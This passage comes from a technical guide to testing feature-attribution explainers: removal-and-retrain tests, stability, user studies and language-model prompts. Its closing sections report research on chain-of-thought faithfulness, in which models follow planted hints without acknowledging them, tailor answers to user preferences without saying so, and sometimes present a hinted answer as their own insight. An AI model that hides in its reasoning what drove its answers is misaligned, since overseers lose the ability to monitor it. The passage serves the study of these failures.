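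The correlation matrix captures only straight-line relationships between pairs of features, so the simulated patients will differ from real ones in ways that are hard to list. Liu and colleagues accept that synthetic data almost certainly differ from real data. To measure the difference, they train one model on real wines and another of the same kind on simulated wines, then compare the two models' explanations for real wines that neither has seen. The analyst could do the same for the heart table with the original diagnoses and copied labels, using the 89 held-out patients.

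With simulated data, unlike data from real patients, the analyst can also raise the correlation between ST depression and ST slope in small steps, retrain the model each time, and record the correlation at which the explainer starts crediting the wrong feature.

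## Whether the tests agree with each other and with usefulness to people

A removal test checks how an explainer ranks the 13 real features. Noise columns don't test that ranking, and planted columns and hand-written formulas test the explainer on a model other than the clinic's. In a removal test, the analyst replaces the highest-ranked features with an uninformative value, such as each column's average, and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. If the explainer is right to rank ST depression above cholesterol, removing ST depression should cause a larger fall than removing cholesterol.

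The altered records are unlike the training data, though, and this can reduce accuracy more than the missing information does. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect with a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the original fall therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered photographs.

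### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explainer, they removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from every training and test image, starting with those ranked highest. They then trained five networks from scratch and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map. Yet it had come first in the removal test on electrocardiograms, which involved no retraining.

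Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on an artificial table with 16 columns:

$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0$$

The signal *z* appears only in the first four columns, while the disturbance η appears in all 16. The researchers removed the 12 columns without the signal first, which is the worst possible order. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began to remove the four informative columns. They conclude that a completely wrong ranking can look good in a test without retraining.

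The 12 columns are suppressors, like age in the blood pressure example, so the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly shows that the original model relied on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the other four columns, so ROAR was also right about where the signal was.

ROAR can also give a low score to a faithful explainer when features can replace each other. If a forest relies entirely on ST depression, a retrained forest may predict almost as well from ST slope, making ST depression seem unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing features in steps and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last substitute is removed.

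Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that they could often improve a method's ROAR score by processing its maps without reference to the model or the data, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets, probably because removing pixels by a blurred map takes out a whole patch at once, including the neighbouring pixels from which a new network could recover what was missing. In a table of heart data, an explainer that wrongly shared ST depression's credit with ST slope might score better for the same reason, because the analyst would remove both early.

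### When an explanation gives away the diagnosis

Some removal tests work in reverse, keeping only the highest-ranked features and measuring how well a model predicts from them. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, showed that these tests can overrate LIME, SHAP and other methods that explain one chosen class. Suppose a patient with heart disease has a high maximum heart rate, which points away from the disease. A method that explains the disease class will rank heart rate last. If the analyst keeps only the top features, the model will give the disease a higher probability than it does with all 13 features.

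If the analyst chooses which class to explain by looking up the true diagnosis, the explanation leaks that diagnosis into the test. On electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, the few features that many methods ranked highest predicted the true label better than the full set of features did. Imperfect estimation could also produce this result, but methods that cannot leak the label on average showed a smaller gain over the full set.

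Explaining the predicted class prevents this leak, though the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores should also help, because features that count strongly against the diagnosis then stay near the top.

Retraining creates another problem. Suppose an explainer ranks age first for everyone with the disease and cholesterol first for everyone without it. If the analyst keeps only each patient's top feature, a retrained model can predict the diagnosis from which column is present, whatever its value. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by training a single model on records with randomly hidden features and using it to evaluate every explainer. Removing the same columns for all patients also avoids the problem, but it tests only a global ranking.

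### The AGOP-IxG study

*AGOP-IxG* tested five explainers for noise mass on artificial data and ran ROAR on real data. The author's own method, also called AGOP-IxG, starts with the gradient *g* for one case and combines it with the gradients for all *n* training cases:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad e_j=(x_j-\bar x_j)\,(g\,M_K)_j$$

The matrix *M* records which combinations of features usually change the network's score. *M<sub>K</sub>* leaves out combinations weaker than 1% of the strongest. The attribution *e* is the adjusted gradient times the distance from the average.

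Each artificial dataset had 5,000 rows, three classes and 20 features, five or six of which determined a row's class. The real datasets were Adult, which records people's incomes, and Credit, which records credit card defaults. The ROAR figure is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, from 0 to 50%. Lower is better in every column.

| Explainer | Noise mass: linear | Noise mass: sparse | Noise mass: interaction | ROAR: Adult | ROAR: Credit |
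|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG had the lowest noise mass on all three tasks but came last on Adult. Scoring all 20 features equally would give a noise mass of 0.75 on the first two tasks and 0.70 on the third, so LIME's 0.629 on the interaction task is only slightly better than that of an uninformative explanation.

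The author concludes that AGOP-IxG is good at explaining individual cases and that the choice of method matters little for global rankings. The first conclusion needs more evidence, because the author designed the method to suppress noise, and a method can suppress noise by being unfaithful to the network. Suppose a network's risk score rises with ST depression at the same rate for every patient, and for one patient in 100 it also rises at that rate with a noise column. If that patient is one unit above average on both columns, each column contributes half of the resulting increase in the score. AGOP-IxG would give the noise column about 1% of the credit, because that column doesn't affect anyone else's score.

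The networks in the study may well have used the noise. They reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels contained random errors, so they had memorised those errors, possibly with the help of the noise features. The author attributes the lower test accuracy entirely to label errors, but a rough calculation from the interaction formula puts the best possible accuracy at about 90%, and the network reached only 84.0%. Some of the noise mass that counted against SHAP may therefore have correctly described an overfitted network.

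The answer key also comes from the formula that generated the data. It rates a feature by its effect on one class's score, but the labels depend only on the differences between the three scores. A feature with the same weight in all three scores would never change a label, so the network would not need to learn it, but the key would still mark it as important.

The study excludes misclassified cases because the network may have used different features from the formula's for them. This is sensible, but the network may also have done so for cases it classified correctly. AGOP-IxG's rankings were the closest to the formula's on all three tasks, so it seems good at recovering the ground truth in the data. One could test whether it is also faithful to the model by comparing its scores for the noise columns with *D*, which directly measures how much a model relies on them.

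The ROAR results are no better as a guide to faithfulness. On Adult, the areas correspond to average accuracies between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% before any removal. The gap between the best method and AGOP-IxG is small, though larger than the variation between the four runs would suggest. Many of Adult's 104 columns are parts of a single answer, such as marital status, coded as separate zeros and ones, so a retrained network can often work out a removed column from the others in its group. Accuracy even rose slightly after the first removals for four of the five methods.

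About 78% of customers in the Credit data did not default, so always predicting "no default" would have been at least as accurate as the original network (77.4%). A drop in accuracy on Credit therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has lost useful information. The study reports no random ranking for comparison, so it cannot show that any of the five methods beat chance.

AGOP-IxG's last place on Adult is therefore little reason to discount its low noise mass. The two ROAR rankings also disagree with each other (rank correlation −0.5), but with only five methods this could easily be chance.

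### Removal scores against known answers

A fairer comparison applies both tests to the same explanations. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) placed one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position in a noisy series of 150 points. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. Combining four patterns with these two kinds of difference gave eight datasets. The researchers trained two kinds of network on each dataset and explained them with plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion.

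They measured how well the highest scores matched the pattern's location. They also ran a removal test without retraining, comparing the network's confidence after removing the most important points with its confidence after removing the least important.

The location score was better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was better for the other class in six of them. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so an explanation that located the pattern well was, at best, only slightly more likely to do well in the removal test.

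Either score could be misleading. Under the location score, an explanation should cover the whole pattern, but a network may recognise a step from its edges alone, as Baer and colleagues point out. The removal score depends on the replacement values. In one case, replacing points with zeros gave scores of 0.21 for the class with the lower pattern and 0.43 for the class with the taller one. Replacing them with random noise gave 0.26 and 0.11, reversing the order even though the explanations were the same. A network may also favour one class whenever a series looks damaged, so removing points hardly lowers its confidence in that class.

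An analyst can check for this problem in the heart table by reporting removal scores separately for patients predicted to be sick and those predicted to be healthy, and by using at least two kinds of replacement. Repeating the test also matters because, with 89 held-out patients and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is about four percentage points, which could hide the effect of removing any single feature.

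### Stability

A stability test checks whether an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Planted-column and removal tests can miss how much LIME's explanations of the same patient vary between runs if the analyst explains each patient only once.

To decide whether two features' scores stay apart over repeated runs, Conti and colleagues compare the distributions *p* and *q* of those scores:

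$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers count a ranking as reliable down to the last position at which all the features so far are at least 0.9 apart. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, two features' average scores must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations to be 0.9 apart.

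Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method can get the maximum score. A faithful method can also score badly if two features are almost equally important. In the two-line rule for heart disease, the exact SHAP values were 0.25 and 0.225. An explainer that was right on average could separate them only if its scores varied by less than about 0.009 between runs.

LIME's results on heart-disease data also suggest that an explanation method can be faithful without being stable. The random explainer's reliable list was at least as long as LIME's for 60% of patients when the model was a logistic regression, compared with 20% when it was a random forest. Yet a linear model should be the easiest kind for LIME to explain, and LIME matched the coefficients of another logistic regression almost perfectly in the Framingham test. This is only a hint, because the data and settings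 differed, and LIME should become more stable with more altered patients per explanation.

Canha (2022), in *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared nine explainers on ten properties, from speed and visual clarity to faithfulness and stability. The explainers were applied to a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, using a heart-disease table with 11 features and 702 patients. Canha reports, without giving scores, that removal with and without retraining gave very similar results and that all the methods beat a random explainer. This is some evidence that the two removal tests can agree on heart data, but it is hard to tell how closely without the scores.

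The stability results are more informative. For the random forest, the variability of scores between repeated explanations of the same patient was 0.28 for one program that estimates Shapley values, 0.06 for another, and 0.12 for LIME. The two Shapley programs estimate the same kind of quantity, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how they sample.

Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which scores a feature by how far the output can move when the feature varies, was the steadiest method, at 0.01. Canha judged it the best overall, and it was also the only method to recover a linear model's weights exactly for every patient. But recovering weights is another coefficient test, so it penalises SHAP for reporting contributions. Canha's supervisor developed CIU, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

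### Whether explanations help people predict the model

An explainer could pass all these tests and still not help anyone who reads its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used film reviews and the Adult income table as data.

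In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's prediction for it, and predicted its output after some of the case's values were changed. They did this first without explanations and then with them.

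The researchers chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. In the forward test, they kept the explained examples separate from the new cases, because a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which would give away the answer.

The table shows the results for the income data, with both tests combined. Anchor finds if-then rules, the decision boundary method shows changes that would flip the prediction, and the prototype method shows a similar case. The students averaged about 71% accuracy without explanations.

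| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% margin | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | ±8.8 | 5.4 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | ±10.1 | 4.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | ±8.6 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | ±10.1 | 4.2 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | ±10.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME clearly improved accuracy, and only on the income data. On the film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by one point, and no method had a clear effect. The income result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers made ten such comparisons. Even if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold.

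Students gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating for the income data, although it hardly helped them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers. The estimated change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so a modest relationship is still possible. This is another reason not to replace the test by asking how good the explanation seems.

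Better predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can name the wrong feature and still match most predictions, as the ST depression rule did for hospital B. The counterfactual test is better at exposing this error. Suppose a forest uses ST depression but the explainer credits ST slope. If the altered record has a different ST slope but the same ST depression, the doctor will expect the forest's prediction to change, but it won't.

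### Whether explanations improve decisions

Doctors mostly want to make good decisions, and predicting the model is only a means to that end. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people classify photographs with an AI system. The maps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. When telling dog breeds apart, people using the system and its maps did worse than the system alone. Common automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the accuracy of these human-AI teams.

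The low correlation shows that a good automatic score is no substitute for testing whether an explanation improves decisions, but it doesn't show that the automatic tests are useless. A team can do worse than the system alone because people overrule correct predictions, and this could happen without any maps. Measuring the effect of the maps requires comparing people who see the prediction and the map with people who see only the prediction. A faithful map may also show that the network relied on the dog's ears, which doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart by their ears.

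Studies with doctors are expensive, so an analyst may want to screen explainers first. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained programs to stand in for participants. Each program receives the information a person would see, such as a patient's record and a LIME explanation, and learns to answer the study's question. Its accuracy on new cases measures how useful that information is for the task. These programs learn from examples, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated user followed a fixed rule and already knew which features were artificial.

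Chen and colleagues report that this approach identified which explanations would help people predict a model, find its faults and reason about altered inputs. It seems most useful for ruling out explainers. If a trained program does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that a person could use, unless the person has medical knowledge that the program lacks. A program's success is weaker evidence, because a program can combine 13 decimal numbers in ways that a busy doctor can't. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, likewise describes replacing people as unrealistic for now, because factors such as cognitive biases affect human decisions.

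*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) said it was unclear whether testing explanations with simulated users would work for real uses, and compared simulated users with real ones in fraud detection. Language models can also simulate users, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that they can bypass the explanations. A simulator that can predict the answer from the patient's record alone will score well with any explanation. The analyst should therefore run each simulator with the real explanation, a random one and none.

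### Choosing a test

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the explainer credit columns that the model ignores? | Add noise columns to a wrapped model that discards them |
| Does it find a column that the model certainly uses? | Plant a column and assign the labels at random |
| Are the sizes and signs of its scores right? | Explain a formula or a set of small trees with known contributions |
| Does this model's output depend on the features ranked highest? | Remove them without retraining, using several kinds of replacement |
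| Do those features carry information that the others can't replace? | Remove them and retrain, with a random ranking for comparison |
| Would the same patient get the same explanation again? | Repeat the explanation with new random seeds |
| Can people predict the model better with the explanation? | Run forward and counterfactual tests, with and without explanations |
| Do people make better decisions with it? | Compare people who see the prediction and explanation with people who see only the prediction |

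## Applying the tests to language models

Suppose the clinic gives a language model a referral letter and asks whether the patient probably has heart disease. The letter has sentences instead of columns, and the clinic can't retrain a commercial model, so it can't add noise columns or random labels to the training data. But it can insert an irrelevant sentence into the prompt, such as "The patient drives a blue car", and check how much influence on the answer an explainer attributes to that sentence.

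Any sentence in a prompt can affect what a language model writes. The model is unlikely to have memorised a link between blue cars and this patient's diagnosis, as a forest might with a random number, but no sentence is irrelevant by construction in the way a shuffled column is. As with noise columns, the analyst has to measure how much the model depends on the sentence before blaming the explainer.

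### Irrelevant sentences in a prompt

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on FeatureSHAP, their version of SHAP for programming. The tasks were to write Python code from a description and to summarise existing code. FeatureSHAP splits a prompt into meaningful parts, such as single requirements or statements, and removes different combinations of them. It then measures how similar each new output is to the original. These similarities take the place of *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula, and the scores for each prompt add up to 1.

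The researchers inserted one irrelevant part into each prompt at a random position. In one version, it was a nonsense statement, such as a claim that zebras navigate caves by sonar. In a harder version, it came from another prompt in the same benchmark, so a task about text might contain an instruction to implement binary search. They kept a prompt only if the insertion did not change the output at all. To limit random differences, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

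The table gives the average score of the inserted part, as a range over four models.

| Inserted part | Task | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini's guess | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Writing code | 0.010–0.029 | – | 0.161–0.180 |
| Nonsense | Summarising code | 0.017–0.049 | – | 0.173–0.194 |
| From another prompt | Writing code | 0.009–0.025 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| From another prompt | Summarising code | 0.017–0.035 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

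FeatureSHAP's median score was zero in every case. The test's design partly explains this, because the researchers kept only prompts where removing the inserted part made no difference, and FeatureSHAP bases its scores on such removals. In a prompt with eight parts, the comparison between the full prompt and the prompt without the inserted part has a weight of one eighth in that part's Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to comparisons where other parts are also missing. The model may respond to the inserted part in those comparisons, so a small nonzero score can be correct.

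The comparison with GPT-5-mini is more worrying. It estimated the scores from the prompt, the output and the list of parts, without any data on how the tested model responded to altered prompts. Its average score was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of eight comparisons, although FeatureSHAP gave a score of exactly zero more often. Vitale and colleagues point out that a language model can recognise an inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the rest of the prompt. An explainer may therefore get a low score on this test by identifying what *ought* to be irrelevant, without any information about the tested model.

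After the researchers excluded prompts with more than 12 parts, roughly 990 coding tasks remained. The nonsense statement left the output unchanged in only 127 to 395 of them (13% to 40%), depending on the model. The researchers discarded the rest. In most of those the statement presumably had some effect, although a commercial model's output can also vary when the prompt stays the same. The discarded prompts could therefore distinguish a faithful explainer, which should score the statement higher on them, from one that judges by content, which would still score it near zero.

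Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, most of them students, who gave FeatureSHAP's explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5 for faithfulness. The participants saw only the prompt, the output and the highlighted parts, so their ratings measure plausibility.

### When the output stays the same but the probabilities change

An inserted sentence can greatly change a model's probabilities without changing its output. Suppose the clinic's model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the sentence about the car lowers it to 0.55. Greedy decoding produces "yes" both times. If the clinic sampled from these probabilities instead, "no" would become nine times as common.

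Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, criticise tests that only check whether the most probable answer changes. Such a test counts a rise from 49% to 51% as an influence but can miss a rise from 1% to 49%. They measure the whole shift with the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

*P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each answer *y* before and after the insertion. With two possible answers, the distance is 0.02 for the rise from 49% to 51%, 0.48 for the rise from 1% to 49%, and 0.40 for the car.

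Small changes in token probabilities add up in longer outputs. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model has a 37% chance of producing exactly that text when it samples. If an inserted sentence lowers each probability to 0.97, the chance falls to 5%, but greedy decoding still gives the same text.

The filter is still valid for FeatureSHAP, which explains the generated text, but an explainer that works with probabilities could correctly give credit to a sentence that passed the filter. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the analyst can calculate the probability of the original output with and without the sentence. If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the analyst can ask the question many times with and without the sentence and compare how often each answer appears. With 100 answers for each version, the standard error of each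 frequency is up to five percentage points, so small effects will go unnoticed.

### Features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers use these features because many respond to one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

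Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP could identify the features affected by a known edit. They used the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then applied SHAP to the classifier.

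They then made 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. For removals, they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. For insertions, they added "it was" and a sentiment word to the end of a sentence that had none. The features whose activity changed were the correct answers, and other features served as distractors.

Here, the AUROC (area under the ROC curve, as in the electrocardiogram tests) is the probability that an edited feature scores higher than a distractor, so random scoring would give 0.5.

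| Source of the scores | Removals | Insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP (one sentence) | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| Global SHAP (average over many sentences) | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| The classifier's weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |

SHAP did little better than chance on removals. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a removal spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They conclude that attribution methods find the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

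The difference may have other causes. The researchers recorded the features only at the last token. An inserted sentiment word always came just before the final full stop, whereas a deleted word could have been much earlier. SHAP also compares a sentence with the average sentence, not with the version before the deletion. Once "wonderful" is gone, a feature that responds to that word is as inactive as in most other sentences, so SHAP should give the feature a score near zero. Using SHAP to explain the original sentence, which still contains the word, might work better.

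Local SHAP's score of 0.792 for insertions is no evidence that it identified what had changed in a particular sentence, because global SHAP, which ranks the features in the same order for every sentence, did exactly as well. The answer key also has a weakness, because a feature can change without affecting the classifier, and a faithful explainer should then rank that feature low.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed the activity of 116 features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The sizes of the global SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the sizes of these shifts (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network), and the signs of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the shifts. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the shifts were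 measured in GPT-2.

### Hints as planted features

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test this explanation with a planted feature, in this case a hint that points to a wrong answer. They ask the same question without the hint and then with it. If the model switches to the wrong answer the hint points to, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete explanation should mention it.

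*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and others. In 2023 they showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others used six kinds of hints to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

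Young tried similar hints on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also depended on the type of hint, and was 35.5% for hints that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation and 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

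These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier 39%, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason. For hints attributed to a Stanford professor, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% with a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and accepted any match. It was 53.9% with a method that asked a language model whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Much of the gap may therefore come from reasoning that mentions the hint without relying on it.

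Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 science questions that it had answered correctly in at least half of its attempts. A model may choose the hinted answer by chance, so they subtracted the rate at which it did so without a hint:

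$$\Delta=\text{share following the hint without acknowledging it}-\text{share choosing that answer without a hint}$$

When the hint was just a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, Δ ranged from 0.03 (about two questions out of 60) for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 (about 23 out of 60) for GPT-5.5.

Other hints required a calculation to find the suggested answer. Δ then fell close to zero for most models and was 0.05 for GPT-5.5. This may be because a model has to write out a calculation that it can't do internally, which reveals the hint. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

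In a real clinic, a misleading cue might appear in a patient's records instead of in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this difference with 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. The models answered questions with two opposing sides and received information about which side the user preferred. This information came from either the user's message or a software tool, as either a summary or raw material such as emails. The researchers measured how often the reasoning for answers that matched the preference included an explicit decision to tailor them.

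For all 15 models, this rate was lower when the information came from a tool, and lower when it was raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rates themselves are hard to interpret because only 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference, and some of those probably matched by coincidence, with no decision to report. Coincidence is less likely to explain the gap, because the text was identical in the user's message and the tool's output. A clinic that tests its model only with hints in the doctor's question could overestimate how often the reasoning reveals a cue in the records.

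### What a missing hint shows, and what a mention doesn't

If a hint changed a model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, a reader can't learn from the reasoning why the answer changed. This is a serious failure for anyone using the reasoning to monitor the model, but the omission doesn't show that the stated reasons are false or had no effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many explanations that leave out the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took such explanations from three small models and replaced all the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers.

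Reasoning can influence a model's answer and still mislead the reader. Dhoot and colleagues examined OLMo-3 at several stages of its training. At one stage, when the model followed a hint, it often searched for an argument that led to the hinted answer and presented the result as its own insight. The argument may have helped produce the answer, but it concealed the hint's role.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a professor's hint was close to 0.9. They take this as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. However, at least one of 16 would mention the hint 89% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of doing so, and a doctor normally reads only one explanation. Extra explanations hardly helped when the hints were in metadata.

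An explanation that mentions the hint doesn't prove that the model relied on it, because the model may have reached its answer independently and only compared it with the hint at the end. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation could avoid every omission by repeating the whole prompt. They therefore check whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that had little effect.

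They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions for Llama 2 models, then correlated each word's effect on the probabilities with whether the explanation mentioned it. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words left out | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
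| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 |

The explanations of the common-sense questions look better if only omissions are counted, because they tended to repeat much of the question. They also repeated words that hardly mattered, so a mention revealed little about a word's influence. The clinic can run the same check on its own model by inserting some hints that change the answer and others that barely shift the answer probabilities, then comparing how often the reasoning mentions each kind.
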